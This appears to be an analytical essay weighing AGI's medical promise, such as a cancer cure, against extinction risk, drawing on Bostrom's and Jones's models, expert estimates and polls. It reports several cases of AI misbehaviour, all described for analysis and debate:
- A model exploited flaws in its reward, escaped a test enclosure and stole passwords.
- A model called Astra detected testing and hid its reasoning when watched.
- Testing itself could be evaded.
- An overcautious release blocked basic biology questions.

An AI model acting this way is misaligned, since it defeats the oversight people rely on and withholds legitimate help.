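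Fifteen years later, her risk is rising. Among carriers of her mutation, one in four get breast cancer by 40, twice the average woman's lifetime risk. Her mother, who has the same mutation, was diagnosed at 45. A few weeks before the essay appeared, surgeons removed Pierson's ovaries, which caused immediate menopause and left her unable to bear children naturally. She writes that this would be "a fabulous time" for a superintelligent AI to cure cancer, yet she hoped that progress would slow and that GPT-6 would disappoint.

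One reason is that she doesn't expect the cure soon, "certainly not enough to bet my life on it". Like Javorsky, she thinks that scarce data and slow trials hold cancer research back more than a lack of intelligence does. She also thinks people have barely used the AI they already have. Her doctoral students now analyse medical data by describing what they want in plain English instead of writing code, and one recently told her excitedly about a discovery made with AI's help.

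Her other reason is that AI will affect much more than cancer. If a cure were the only result of building more powerful systems, she would welcome them. She cites the release of Anthropic's model Fable 5 as an example of how unprepared institutions are. Anthropic feared that people would use the model to develop biological weapons, so at first it stopped the model from answering most basic questions about biology. This made it less useful for cancer research than weaker models. A couple of days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic shut it down entirely.

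AI Brief's *AI professor argues cancer promise does not justify rushing frontier AI* (2026) reports that the professor would wait longer for medical gains if that gave society more time to deal with the effects of AI on jobs, inequality, surveillance, warfare and people's sense of meaning.

Most of these are not dangers to survival, so Pierson's case doesn't depend on extinction. Readers who find extinction far-fetched can accept her case more easily, but the case loses the strongest reason for delay. Letting patients die to reduce inequality is harder to justify than letting them die to keep everyone alive. Her position is reasonable largely because she thinks a slowdown would do patients little harm. Someone who believed Amodei's forecast of 95% fewer cancer deaths would expect patients to lose much more by waiting.

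An accelerationist could also read the Fable 5 episode differently, since caution made the model useless to cancer researchers. And Pierson can accept a delay for herself, but not for other carriers of her mutation.

### Other threats to survival

If survival comes first, the dangers that AI could remove matter as much as those it creates. A writer in the online magazine Persuasion argued in July 2026 that AI is much more likely to reduce the real threats to humanity than to add to them. The article's examples include engineered viruses, asteroids, runaway climate change, and mass starvation after the collapse of supply chains, electricity grids or financial systems. The writer supports testing and approval for the most powerful systems, but fears that holding AI back could deprive people of the tools they need to survive.

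For this argument to succeed, AGI has to remove more risk than it adds. Suppose other threats have a 5% chance of wiping out humanity this century, and AGI would lower that chance by 3 percentage points. Building AGI would then be worth a 2% risk of extinction from AGI itself, but not a 10% risk. If the other threats are spread evenly over the century, waiting ten years gives up only 0.3 percentage points of protection. On these figures, the argument supports building AGI eventually but gives little reason to hurry.

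Climate change adds little to the argument for building AGI quickly. Few scientists expect it to kill everyone, and delaying AGI by a year would add very little warming. Astronomers already track large asteroids without AGI, using telescopes and specialised software.

Engineered viruses are a better example, and the article in Persuasion acknowledges that AI could help people design them as well as develop vaccines. The two uses can be hard to separate. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk*, Anthropic blocked a request for help with making chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes, progressively more harmful. Such research could lead to better vaccines or to a more dangerous virus. Attackers can also move faster than defenders, since a new virus can spread around the world in weeks and even the COVID vaccines took months to develop.

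### How likely extinction is

Häggström fears AI because he thinks people could build, perhaps soon, a machine far better than they are at whatever it takes to seize control of the world. Unless developers align it, the machine may acquire goals that conflict with human welfare. A very intelligent system could have almost any goal, and almost any goal gives it a reason to keep itself running and to gather resources. In Bostrom's example, an AI told to make paper clips turns the planet into factories.

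Bengio describes how this could happen even if developers gave the AI good rules. They would have to write the rules in ordinary language, which always leaves gaps. When a task is hard to do within the rules, an AI cleverer than the best legal team would look for a loophole, as lawyers do with contracts.

Laboratory tests offer some evidence that systems behave this way. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* describes an experiment on a model that had learned to exploit flaws in how its trainers rewarded it. During a test of its hacking skills, the model broke out of a simulated enclosure, stole passwords and attacked computer infrastructure to finish its task. Because the setting was artificial, the result is stronger evidence of a tendency than of a present danger.

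Numerical estimates of the danger vary widely. The table combines figures from Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) with statements reported elsewhere.

| Person | Estimate | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Above 10% | AI kills all humans | Next ten years |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | AI wipes out humans, or takes control from them | After superintelligence, or none given |
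| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10–25% | A catastrophic outcome | None given |
| Elon Musk | About 20% | "Doom" | None given |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "Doom" | None given |
| Yann LeCun | Much less likely than nuclear holocaust | "Doom" | None given |

Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, gave his figure in September 2026, after his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The figure is Hubinger's personal view, not the company's. According to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*, he also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, and was "not clearly on track" to find one. He considers the risk from current models low.

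Hinton's 10–20% is the estimate people quote most often, but sources describe it differently. Fortune gives it as the chance that AI wipes out humans once superintelligence exists, and TechSpot as the chance that AI eventually takes control from them. The difference matters because an AI that took control but left people alive might still treat their cancers. Hinton has said that his own estimate is above 50% and that he lowers it out of respect for people he knows who disagree. He told CNN that anyone who offers such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

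Gold (2026), a software engineer, argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that people should stop putting numbers on existential risk from AI. Gold objects that when the public hears "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic, they take it for an expert estimate. But nobody has ever observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one.

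This is a fair complaint about how people present the numbers. Hubinger's 10% is one person's judgement, not a summary of thousands of past cases like an actuary's. But without data nobody can establish that the risk is 0.1% either. Someone who refuses to give a number still has to decide whether to go ahead, and if they do, they are treating the risk as acceptably small.

Others dismiss the danger itself. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, calls it "a made-up risk" that owes its popularity to science fiction. In Mounk's *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, he compares it to the chance that hostile aliens will land tomorrow. He can't rule it out, but he would worry about biological and nuclear war instead. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told the Associated Press that such fears appeal to "a certain childish style of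 thinking" and help the companies recruit.

The article in Persuasion argues in more detail that intelligence is not a single quantity on which a machine could overtake people, that self-improvement must level off as other processes do, and that machines won't develop goals of their own. The first claim may be true without making AI any safer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, agrees that machine and human intelligence are not directly comparable, but warns that a system could be dangerous if it surpassed people in enough areas. Self-improvement probably does level off, but nobody knows whether it would do so near the human level or far above it. The laboratory tests already count against the third claim, since nobody asked the model to steal passwords.

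Amodei is between the two camps. He takes the risk seriously, but in an essay that Häggström quotes, he wrote that people who don't build AI every day underestimate how often "clean-sounding stories" about its behaviour turn out to be wrong. Häggström replies that if laboratory work has given Amodei reasons to expect a better outcome, he should say what they are.

The next year or two may not settle the matter. In November 2026 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *AI #194*, reported the remark but advised readers to also be ready for 2029 to look mostly normal. If Hubinger's figure were exactly 10%, humanity would have a 90% chance of surviving the decade, so a quiet 2027 would be weak evidence that he was wrong.

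### What assurance could mean

Bengio says people should have "very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about". A mathematical proof would be the strongest evidence, but developers can't prove that an AI will do no harm until they can define harm exactly, and Bengio doubts that anyone can. A proof that the AI obeys its owners wouldn't be enough for him either, because the owners might use it to oppress everyone else. He wants political institutions that could prevent this.

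The builders of the first atomic bomb faced a similar problem, though they had much better theory to help them. Some feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on earth. Three physicists concluded that this was very unlikely, but they ended their report, dated 1946, by calling further work on the subject "highly desirable". The builders had already tested the bomb in July 1945. Häggström notes that OpenAI used similar language in 2023. It said that GPT-4 was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, added that fully understanding such risks would take more research, and released the model.

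OpenAI argued that GPT-4 lacked the ability to do much damage. That is the easiest kind of assurance to give, because testers can set a model dangerous tasks and see whether it fails. Axios reports that the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* still described current systems as incapable of causing humanity to lose control. Once a model can do the dangerous tasks, however, its developer has to show that it won't do them or that someone would stop it in time, and both are much harder to test.

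Häggström describes three weaknesses in the tests. No finite number of tests can cover every situation a model will meet in use. A clever model could detect that it is being tested and respond by behaving well or hiding some of its capabilities. And testers have to run a model before they know whether it is dangerous, so a highly manipulative one could manipulate the testers.

The second weakness has now appeared in practice. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that researchers found that, about half the time, OpenAI's Astra recognized that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. The writer in Persuasion had offered this visible reasoning as a sign that AI is becoming easier to understand. OpenAI had paused its largest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more tests.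 The testers then told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, but the company released it anyway.

Outside evaluators can offer assurance only if they have access to the model and someone has the power to act on their findings. Neither is guaranteed. Outlook India reports that Anthropic did not give its model Claude Mythos 5.1 to safety organisations outside the United States, including Britain's AI Security Institute. Since 2025, OpenAI's rules have allowed it to relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. A stricter system would forbid releasing any model whose evaluators could not reach a conclusion. That would put the burden of proof on developers, as Häggström wants and as drug regulators already do with drug makers.

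Regulators could instead set a ceiling on risk. Aviation rules require that any failure that would destroy an airliner happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can check this because they know how often the parts fail. For AI, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested that each person choose a "Faust parameter", the highest chance of extinction they would accept in return for continued AI development. His own is 2%, because he thinks other dangers threaten humanity and AI might avert them. Häggström says only that his is far below the present risk, which he puts well above 10%.

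Häggström warns against applying such a ceiling to one model at a time. If every release had a 2% chance of ending the world, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. To keep the total risk at 2%, each of the 35 could carry a risk of at most about 0.06%. This calculation assumes that the risk from each release is independent of the others. If the danger depended mainly on one unknown fact, such as whether current alignment methods work at all, the total would grow more slowly, because each safe release would make the next look safer.

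A ceiling also can't be enforced while people disagree this much about the risk. Hubinger's estimate is more than five times Aaronson's limit, whereas Kaplan's would presumably fall far below it. There is no obvious place to set the ceiling, either. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. But he doesn't treat that as decisive, because philosophers still disagree about whether it makes sense to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses. And someone who thinks AGI would end ageing can rationally accept a higher ceiling than someone who expects only better cancer drugs.

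## Models that weigh cures against extinction

Several researchers have built models to estimate the highest risk of extinction worth accepting for AGI's benefits. Their answers range from almost zero to 97%. The models differ mainly in how many years of life AGI would add and in whether people not yet born count.

In 2003, Nick Bostrom took the impersonal view, which includes future generations, and concluded that safety matters far more than speed. In 2026 he took the person-affecting view, which leaves them out, and found that an extinction risk as high as 97% could be acceptable.

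### Safety before speed

Bostrom (2003) argues in *Astronomical waste* that advanced technology could support a vast number of happy lives across the reachable universe, so every year without this technology wastes an enormous amount of possible happiness. He nevertheless concludes that utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible, should try to raise the chance that humanity ever settles the universe and worry much less about how soon.

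This follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose a settled civilisation would last a billion years at a steady size. A year's delay would then lose a billionth of the civilisation's value, while one percentage point of extinction risk would lose a hundredth, as much as ten million years of delay. A century's pause would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by more than 0.00001 percentage points.

Today's cancer patients hardly affect that sum, which many people find hard to accept. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, say the argument goes too far, because it would justify demanding extreme sacrifices from everyone now alive to reduce existential risk. They think a democratic government can't base its policy on that argument and doesn't need to, since ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more to prevent catastrophes.

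### The 97% limit

Bostrom begins his 2026 paper with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He estimates that the average living person would live another 40 years without it, which is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He supposes that medicine with superintelligence could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that constant risk, people would live another 1 / 0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400.

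If the launch has a chance *x* of immediately killing everyone, people can expect (1 − *x*) × 1,400 more years. That is more than 40 years as long as *x* is below about 97% (1 − 40/1,400).

The limit depends on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence raised the remaining 40 years only to 60, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. The general formula also allows for a change in the quality of life. Launching is better if

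*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after. With a constant death rate, life expectancy is 1 divided by that rate. If life after the launch lasted 60 years and was also twice as good, the limit would rise from 33% to 67%.

### Ending cancer alone

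Companies usually promise a cure for cancer, which would add far less than 1,400 years of life. Bostrom does not calculate a limit for that case, but his formula can, given how much longer people would live if nobody died of cancer. Taiwan's interior ministry puts that gain at 3.46 years, based on the country's life table for 2023 (Taipei Times, 2024). If a cure raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 43.46, the limit would be 1 − 40/43.46, or about 8%. A gain of 3 years would give a limit of 7%. An estimate for Kuwait puts the gain at under two years, which would give a limit of about 4%.

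The gain is small because most people who escape cancer soon die of something else. Cancer causes about a quarter of all deaths in Taiwan, but many of those deaths are in old age.

So if AGI would cure cancer and do nothing else for health, even someone who cared only about living as long as possible should refuse a 10% risk of extinction, a figure that Anthropic's head of alignment research thinks is too low. Limits near 97% on the acceptable risk come from assuming that AGI would end ageing. A speaker who uses cancer to justify a large gamble is therefore relying on a much bigger medical promise than a cure for cancer.

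A second calculation, also not in Bostrom's paper, compares deaths directly. With 8.3 billion people now alive, each percentage point of extinction risk means 83 million expected deaths. Cancer kills 9.8 million people a year, so this equals about eight and a half years of cancer deaths worldwide.

Counting deaths treats the loss of an 80-year-old as equal to the loss of a child. The National Cancer Institute also measures years of life lost, meaning how much longer an average person of the same age, race and sex would have lived. Taiwan's figures imply a loss of about 13 years for each cancer death (an average of 3.46 years per person across the population, divided by the 26% of people who die of cancer). Extinction would take 40 years from the average person.

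On that basis, one percentage point of extinction risk is an expected loss of about 3.3 billion years of life, and a year of cancer deaths is a loss of about 130 million. The point of risk then equals 25 years of cancer deaths instead of eight and a half. If people who die of cancer worldwide lose an average of 20 years, which is possible because people in poorer countries often die younger, it equals 17 years of cancer deaths.

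### How long to wait

Few critics of AGI want to give it up forever, so the choice between now and never is somewhat artificial. Bostrom's second model lets people wait while safety research lowers the risk. They die at the usual rate in the meantime. If the launch comes after *t* years, the average person can expect this many more years of life:

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)) / *m*₁

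The first part is the time people live before the launch. The second part is the chance of being alive at the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow. The risk today is *p*₀, and *r* is the rate at which research reduces it. If the risk falls by a fraction *g* each year, *r* is −ln(1 − *g*).

Waiting helps as long as the extra safety adds more expected years of life than deaths during the wait take away. The gain and loss are equal when the remaining risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*). The table uses Bostrom's formula to give that risk level for several speeds of research, along with the best wait from three starting risks.

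| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
| 5% | 32% | None | 9 years | 18 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 20% | 10% | 3 years | 7 years | 9 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 4 years | 5 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waits are longest when research moves at a moderate speed. They are short when it is very fast, because the work is soon done, and when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little.

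For someone who counts only their own life, the best launch date can still carry a high risk. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best plan is to wait nine years and launch at 32%. This gives the average person an expected 774 more years of life, compared with 700 for launching at once. Waiting until the risk fell to 1% would take 76 years, and about 85% of the people now alive would die before the launch. The average person's expected remaining life would then be only about 240 years.

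### Discounting and caution

The 1,400 years matter less to anyone who gives distant years less weight. With a discount rate of 3%, a year of life a century from now counts about a twentieth as much as a year of life today. This rate lowers the limit in the choice between now and never from 97% to about 44%, and it lengthens the best wait in the example above from nine years to 15.

Discounting can also favor building AGI sooner, because an impatient person wants the benefits to start early. Bostrom finds that it has this effect if life after AGI would be far better as well as longer.

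Bostrom also allows for caution about gambling with one's life. Few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die on the spot, though the average outcome is the same as not playing. He uses a level of caution taken from health economics, at which a person would want roughly a 60% chance of winning to take that bet. This lengthens many of the waits, but without discounting it lowers the 97% limit only to about 93%, because the potential gain is so large.

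Once future years are discounted, the result therefore depends much less on the assumed length of life after AGI and heavily on the discount rate. People who share Bostrom's hopes for medicine could set limits of 97% or 44%, depending on how much they value life in the 22nd century.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Safety research may not progress at a constant speed. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once it exists, they can study the real system and use it to help with the research. Bostrom therefore expects very rapid progress for some weeks or months after AGI becomes possible, fast progress for about a year, roughly the pre-AGI pace for several years, and very little progress after that.

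If so, a month's delay reduces the risk most when it comes just after AGI is ready and before anyone deploys it widely. In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI sooner than developers otherwise would and then pause for a few months or years, a strategy he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one case where AGI would normally take five years, the best launch date is 1.3 years away.

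The plan relies on AGI being safe to study before it is safe to release. A dangerous system might escape during testing, as one model did from a simulated enclosure. Someone must also be willing to stop once AGI is ready, when the commercial pressure would be greatest. Bostrom thinks a developer could use its lead over competitors to pause, but he says such leads are now a few months at most. Hurrying towards AGI and then failing to pause would be worse than going slowly throughout or carrying out his plan.

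In another version of the model, people don't know how dangerous the system is. They start by treating seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely, so their average estimate is 50%. As safety research progresses, they run tests, and the chance that the system fails each test equals its real risk at the time. Passing a single test at the start would lower the average to about 20%, and failing it would raise the average to 80%. They launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing.

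This is a better policy than setting a date in advance, but it needs tests that a dangerous system can't recognise and pass by behaving well. Bostrom stresses that it also needs decision-makers who will act on a bad result.

Other medical progress would also affect when to launch AGI. Suppose people became confident that age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years without AGI. Bostrom calculates that postponing AGI for 50 years would then lead to fewer deaths than a ten-year delay would now. This gives supporters of narrow AI another argument, since treatments that don't need AGI would also reduce the number of deaths caused by delaying it. Bostrom agrees that such treatments could push the best launch date back considerably, but critics complain that he never estimates how likely they are.

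### When wealth counts as well

*The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, includes money as well as years of life. In its model, AI could raise economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but might kill everyone. How much risk that justifies depends mostly on gamma (γ), which measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, without limit. If γ is 2 or more, well-being has an upper limit, however rich people become.

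Jones first supposes that each year of running the AI carries a 1% risk of extinction. With γ at 1, the best choice is to run it for 40 years, which would make people 55 times as rich at a total risk of about one in three. With γ at 2, the best choice is to stop after four and a half years, with incomes up by 57% and a total risk of 4%. If the risk is 2% a year, the best choice with either value of γ is not to run it at all.

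In his second model, the risk of extinction occurs only once, at the start, and AI can lengthen lives. The table shows the highest risk worth taking. In the last two columns, AI immediately makes everyone infinitely rich.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
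| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ at 2, even infinite wealth justifies an extinction risk of only about 7%, but halving the death rate raises the limit to around 30%. Jones explains that longer lives are "in the same units" as extinction risk. A person who is already rich gains little from more money but may gain a great deal from another century of life.

Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy in Jones's model, from 100 years to 200, whereas ending cancer would lengthen lives by only about 4%. If ending cancer is the only medical gain and γ is 2, his formula gives a limit of about 7%, compared with 4.9% for growth alone. Bostrom's formula gives a similar limit of 7% or 8%, but Jones's figure includes a large gain in wealth.

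One of Jones's results seems to contradict *Astronomical waste*. When he gives more weight to the future, the acceptable risk rises instead of falling, to about 91% if AI halves the death rate. This happens because his model compares using AI now with never using it, so future generations get long lives only if the present one accepts the risk. If people could wait until AI was safer, those generations could have long lives without the large risk. Jones acknowledges that waiting may be better while the risk can still be lowered.

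In Houlden's (2024) extension of *The AI Dilemma*, faster economic growth from sources other than AI weakens the case for taking large risks, because people still get richer without taking them. Houlden also modelled pauses, and in August 2025 corrected an error in the code. The corrected version favours a pause in some cases where the original did not.

### Paying for safety

Besides launching AI or waiting, a society can pay to make it safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI will be built and asks how much reducing the risk would be worth. American agencies value preventing a death at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of US output per person. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4% of its output in the COVID-19 pandemic, which carried a mortality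 risk of around 0.3%.

In Jones's main example, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone after ten years, and spending could eliminate up to half of that risk. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of national output every year, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. Jones then ran ten million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1% of output, but in a third of the simulations it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it.

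These calculations count only people alive today. If they are roughly right, even someone who cares nothing for future generations and wants AGI soon should support far more spending on safety. That conclusion is uncertain because nobody knows how much risk a billion dollars of safety research removes, and Jones simply assumes a wide range.

### Background risk and launch risk

If extinction matters more than anything else, the calculation counts other threats to humanity instead of ordinary deaths. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk, such as an asteroid strike, builds up for as long as people are exposed to it. A step risk comes from a single event, such as the launch of the first superintelligence. Delaying that launch can make it safer, but leaves people exposed to state risks for longer.

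McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research removes about one percentage point. Delaying superintelligence by a year is then worthwhile if all other dangers add less than one point of risk during that year. Asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural threats add about 0.0001 points a year. Human-made dangers are much larger and harder to estimate, but even a 10% risk over a century would average only 0.1 points a year.

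McAleese describes the estimates as very uncertain, and the result could easily reverse if the world were on the edge of nuclear war. But the argument doesn't need precise figures, because the one point of risk that safety research removes each year is ten times the 0.1 points that a year of delay adds. Safety research could be several times less productive than McAleese thinks, and delay would still reduce the total risk.

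The same approach shows that the two views favour different launch dates, even with the same assumptions about AI, because they differ on what makes waiting dangerous. Suppose AI risk starts at 50% and research lowers it by a tenth each year. In Bostrom's model, the danger of waiting is an ordinary person's 2.5% yearly chance of dying, and the best time to launch is when AI risk reaches 19%, after nine years. If the danger is instead a 0.1% yearly chance of human extinction from other causes, the best time to maximise humanity's chance of survival is when AI risk reaches about 1%, after 38 years.

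### Whether people alive today are all that counts

Bostrom says that he is taking only the person-affecting view, and Häggström calls this statement a "deniability clause". Anyone alarmed by the results can be told that the results just follow from one set of assumptions, while readers who want to build AGI quickly can still use them. Häggström thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for publishing this analysis first and leaving the impersonal one for later. He fears that policymakers will read the published analysis as advice.

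Replying to similar criticism online, Bostrom said he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He considers it one part of a more complicated ethics and thinks it useful to study the parts separately. He also noted that governments spend far more on present citizens than on distant generations. His critics answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether any will exist. Countries plan, for example, to store nuclear waste safely for centuries.

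One critic tested how much a little concern for the future would matter by supposing that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. In the example where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the wait would grow from nine years to about 22, and the risk at launch would fall from 32% to 16%. The winners in Bostrom's model live so long that they could give up a lot, since a tenth of 774 years is more than a present lifetime. Anyone who cares at all about future people should therefore treat his waits as too short.

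Bostrom has also said that he does not consider a 97% risk acceptable. The figure is only the level of risk below which a launch would raise average life expectancy under the simplest model's assumptions. He writes in the paper that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he lists many ways a pause could go wrong. For instance, it might come too early and leave people unwilling to pause again when a pause would help more. It might also drive the work into military programmes, or let computer hardware improve so much that AI advances suddenly once the pause ends.

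Häggström points out that in some of Bostrom's cases, launching immediately is best even at a risk of 95%. In the basic waiting model, this is true only if safety research lowers the risk by less than about 0.06% a year. Such research would then be practically useless, which few people on either side believe.

### Averages and unequal gains

A 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years gives the same average life expectancy as the certain death of 97% of people while the rest live for 1,400 years. Critics of Bostrom's model argue that nobody would accept the certain deaths, and that the gamble is worse because it would probably leave no survivors to rebuild. Jones recognises the same problem in his own work and says that treating the two cases differently could justify lower limits on acceptable risk.

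Bostrom replied that deliberately killing most of humanity differs morally from letting a technology go ahead, even if the numbers match. People may also object to the certain version because it treats winners and losers unequally. Both distinctions are reasonable, but they depend on values that his formula leaves out. If those values can make the certain version unacceptable, they might also make a gamble with everyone's life unacceptable.

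The average also doesn't show who would gain. Suppose only a tenth of people could get the treatments against ageing, and everyone else kept their 40 years. Average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, and the limit would still be 77%. But nine out of ten people would gain no extra years, so for them the limit would be zero.

Even if everyone gets the treatments, the best time to launch depends on a person's age and health. When research lowers the risk by 5% a year, Bostrom's formula favours launching once the risk falls to 79% for a patient with about five years to live, and to 23% for a young person with 60. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait. That is a fair point about a patient's own interests, but it is less clear that a child should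 face a risk of 79%, or even 40%, because other people are ill.

Bostrom's formulas also include no outcome worse than death. Some critics fear that a badly aligned AI, or a few people who controlled a well-aligned one, might keep everyone else alive in misery. If failure meant 1,400 years of life, each as bad as a year after success would be good, the highest acceptable risk of failure in the simplest model would fall from 97% to 49%.

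### What people want besides years

People may also want their grandchildren to have children, or to live in a world they understand. Bostrom considers people's concern for each other but thinks it mostly cancels out, because an old person may accept a later launch for a grandchild's sake, while the grandchild may want an earlier one to save the grandparent. This doesn't apply to concern for generations not yet born, since they can't want an earlier launch for the sake of people alive now.

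Some people also doubt that they would want to live 1,400 years. One form of this doubt is what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, that it is bad to die before about 70 but living far beyond that adds little. He concedes that this view, if true, would make the best wait significantly longer, because most of the added years would lose their value and young people would have the most to lose. But he rejects it and suspects that people hold it because old age now brings illness and loneliness.

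Bostrom cites a study in which researchers asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year they would exchange for excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most. Those who were still alive a year later would give up even less. The study supports his claim that old people value their lives highly, even in poor health. But the patients were deciding only about their own time, so their answers are weak evidence of whether they would risk their grandchildren's lives to get more of it.

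## What surveys say about the trade

No pollster appears to have asked people how much extinction risk they would accept for a cure for cancer. The closest is an Australian survey that asked people about accepting a small risk of catastrophe in return for longer lives and a solution to climate change. Other pollsters mostly ask about hopes and fears separately, or ask whether AI should slow down without mentioning what people might lose if it did.

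### The Australian survey

In 2025 researchers asked 933 Australians how much risk from AI they would tolerate. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that half of the respondents would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. Eighty percent supported delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority supported delays of 50 years.

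People who cared only about their own life expectancy would accept a higher risk. By Bostrom's formula, going from 40 remaining years to 60 is worth an extinction risk of up to 33%. The median Australian's limit seems to be about 1%, which is also below Scott Aaronson's "Faust parameter" of 2%. Respondents may have been thinking of future generations, or of other people who would share the danger. They may also have doubted the offer. Only 23% trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe, and someone who distrusts the companies has reason to doubt both the 1% and the extra 20 years.

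Whether the ten-year delay is worthwhile depends on what AGI would cure. If catastrophe means extinction, lowering the risk by 4.5 percentage points saves about 370 million expected lives. Cancer would kill about 98 million people during the wait, so the delay is worthwhile if AGI would end only cancer deaths. It is not worthwhile if AGI would end all deaths, because about 620 million people would die during the wait. Over 50 years, cancer alone would kill 490 million people at today's rate, so a delay that long would have to lower the risk by more than 4.5 points to be worthwhile.

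Noetel's account of the delay question mentions the extra safety but not the people who would die waiting for a cure. Some respondents might have been less willing to wait if they had been told how many would die. Noetel also does not define catastrophe, and uses the results to argue for stricter regulation. Still, 80% is well above half, and a majority might favour the shorter delay even if the question mentioned those deaths.

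### Five American polls in one month

In his Townhall column, Joel Thayer cited two polls from September 2026 without naming the pollsters. In one, a majority supported "an immediate halt to superintelligence development", and in the other, 63% of Americans believed the technology could destroy humanity.

The second is a poll by the London firm Public First for Politico. It surveyed 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). The 63% combines three answers: 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's summary that 63% say AI "could destroy humanity one day". The summary is accurate, but it could easily lead readers to think most Americans expect this to happen.

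The closest match for the first is a poll by Data for Progress, a progressive firm, which asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would pause advanced AI until a new regulator had set rules, and would permanently ban superintelligence. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 68% of those voters supported the bill, as did 63% of the Republicans.

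Three other pollsters asked about the pace of AI that month: YouGov (CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026), Ipsos for Reuters (The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*), and Quinnipiac University Poll (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

| Pollster | Dates in September | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress | Early in the month | Over 1,300 likely voters | Support or oppose a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
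| Public First for Politico | 13–15 | 2,064 adults | Pause to reduce risks, or continue for significant benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| YouGov for CBS News | 16–18 | 2,051 adults | What should happen to AI development | Slow it down; very few would stop it completely |
| Ipsos for Reuters | Ended on 20 | 1,277 adults | Would slowing down be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published on 30 | Adults nationwide | Choose one of four paces | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |

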